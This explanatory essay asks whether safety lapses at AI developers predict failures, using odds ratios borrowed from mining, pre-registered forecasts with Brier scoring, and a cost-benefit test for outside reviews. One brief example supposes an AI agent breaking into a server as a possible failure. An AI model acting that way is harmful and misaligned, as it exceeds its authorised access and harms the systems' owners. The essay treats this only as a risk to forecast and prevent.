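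### Borrowing odds ratios from mines

Another approach is to start from a rough probability for AI developers and update it with evidence from a better-studied industry. Suppose a developer without a given warning sign has a 10 per cent chance of a costly failure. This figure is only for illustration. In mining, an additional disabling injury multiplied the odds of a fatal year by about 1.4, and the loss of more than 100 working days multiplied them by about 2.7. Applying these to the developer gives:

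| Odds ratio | Odds of failure | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| No warning sign | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| 1.4 | 1.4 to 9 | 13% |
| 2.7 | 2.7 to 9 | 23% |

The odds ratio has to be applied to the risk for a developer without the sign. If 10 per cent is instead the average risk for all developers, and nine in ten have the sign, then with an odds ratio of 2.7, finding the sign raises the estimate of a developer's risk only from 10 to about 10.6 per cent.

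Statisticians disagree about whether an odds ratio found in one group applies to another group with a different level of risk. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) cites the argument that odds ratios can carry over in this way but ratios of probabilities cannot. For example, multiplying a 40 per cent risk by 2.7 gives an impossible 108 per cent, while multiplying the odds by 2.7 gives a risk of 64 per cent. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (2023) quotes other researchers who think that possibly no measure is "portable".

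Even if the first group is right, that only means the same odds ratio could hold in two industries. A disabling injury and a later death at a mine can come from the same machine, but a late document at an AI company has no obvious physical connection to an agent breaking into a server. The choice of industry also matters, because someone who borrowed the odds ratio from the major airlines, where non-fatal events did not predict deaths, would have no reason to move from 10 per cent. These updates show how far a modest warning sign should move a forecast if it works at AI companies as it does in mines, but they are not evidence that it does.

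### Forecasts registered before the outcome

Unlike these methods, forecasts registered in advance prevent a researcher from noticing a lapse only after the company has failed. Harford (2026) explains in *The problem with P(doom)* that the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters to tie each prediction to an objective measure and a deadline, then waited to see whether it came true. To test whether lapses predict failure, forecasters would have to give a probability of failure for every developer, including those that later turn out to be fine.

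Forecasting questions about safety commitments are hard to write when the commitments are vague. *Where would good forecasts most help AI governance efforts?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes asking whether a leading developer will renege on its safety framework by the end of 2027, if one has built a model that could give dangerous help with weapons of mass destruction. A condition counts as a commitment only if it follows a word such as "will" or "shall", and unclear cases are decided in the company's favor. Formally weakening a commitment counts as reneging, so a company could not avoid a bad result by changing its policy first.

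Small differences in the wording of a forecasting question can decide its answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance that American, British or European authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released.

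In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Together these imply a roughly 16 per cent chance by 2031. But the forecast covers the whole world, so it doesn't show whether developers with more lapses are more dangerous.

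The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) defines as the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. Forecasters expect their best score when they report the probability they believe. Someone who believes the risk is 20 per cent expects a score of 0.16 after saying so, but 0.20 after exaggerating it to 40 per cent.

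Suppose two of the nine developers fail next year. One forecaster ignores lapses and gives every developer a 20 per cent chance of failing. The other gives 40 per cent to the three with the most lapses and 10 per cent to the rest.

| Which developers fail | Score, ignoring lapses | Score, using lapses | Chance if lapses are irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the three | 0.173 | 0.104 | 8% |
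| One from the three | 0.173 | 0.171 | 50% |
| Neither from the three | 0.173 | 0.238 | 42% |

Even if lapses carried no information, the forecaster who used them would do better 58 per cent of the time, usually by a small margin. One year of forecasts therefore couldn't settle whether lapses are informative. *Foresight Arena* (2026), which describes a contest for AI forecasters, calculates that even 50 rounds give only marginal power to tell competitors apart.

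Forecasters should also be scored on every company, not only the ones that fail. Someone who gave all nine developers a 90 per cent chance of failure would score 0.01 on the two that failed but 0.63 overall, where lower is better. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that scoring only extreme events encourages forecasters to exaggerate how likely they are. Disaster histories have a similar flaw because they look only at cases that ended in disaster.

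Rare events cause a different difficulty, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the companies can still score almost perfectly by giving a low probability. In March 2024 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question, *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024), on whether any of the three would pause all training above a certain size for safety reasons before 2026. The community gave this a 2.5 per cent chance at one point, and Metaculus showed 0.1 per cent by October 2025. OpenAI's pauses came in 2026, after the deadline, so both forecasts earn almost perfect scores.

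Less serious events happen more often, so forecasters have more of them to learn from. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four AI models regularly estimate the chance of AI incidents at several levels of severity. Researchers could have such models forecast each developer's incidents with and without a list of its lapses, then compare the forecasts' accuracy. Famous lapses may already be in the models' training data, so the comparison would work best with newly collected ones.

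### Acting on a weak signal

Someone who has to decide whether to take a precaution doesn't need proof that lapses foretell disasters. If a failure would be expensive enough, a small increase in its probability can justify the cost of preventing it. A precaution is worthwhile on average when:

probability of failure × share of failures prevented × loss from a failure > cost of the precaution

Suppose a failure would cost $1 billion, and a $60 million outside review would prevent half of such failures. At a 10 per cent risk, the review saves $50 million on average, which is less than it costs. At 13 per cent, it saves $65 million, which is more than it costs. An odds ratio of only 1.4 is enough to raise the risk from 10 per cent to above 13 per cent and so change the decision.

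The lapse affects the decision here because the risk was already close to 12 per cent, the point at which the review pays for itself. A $5 million review would be worthwhile at any risk above 1 per cent, so developers with clean records should have one too. If the review cost $200 million, even a 23 per cent risk would not justify it. People who think AI accidents could be enormous therefore have a case for cheap precautions at every developer, with or without lapses.

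This comparison assumes that whoever pays for the review also bears the loss. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, which summarises a survey of 272 experts, finds that the people most responsible for addressing AI risks are not those most vulnerable to them. If the developer bore only a tenth of the $1 billion loss, the review would save it at most $50 million, even if failure were otherwise certain. The developer would be better off skipping a review that is worthwhile for society as a whole, so a regulator might have to require it.

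It also needs a best estimate of the probability, not the highest figure the data allow. Using the 45 per cent limit from five clean records would justify spending up to $225 million on the review, and using the limit from a single clean record would justify even more. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits to be cautious can backfire in decisions, and recommends using all the available information instead.

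The calculation is least useful when the possible loss is largest. If a failure would cost $1 trillion, the $60 million review pays for itself at a risk of 0.012 per cent. For human extinction, almost any probability above zero would justify almost any expense. AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that estimates of extinction risk do not come from a validated method, and that governments should explain to the public why they impose costly policies. This objection is strong against drastic measures based on one person's estimate, but weak against a review that would also prevent ordinary break-ins.
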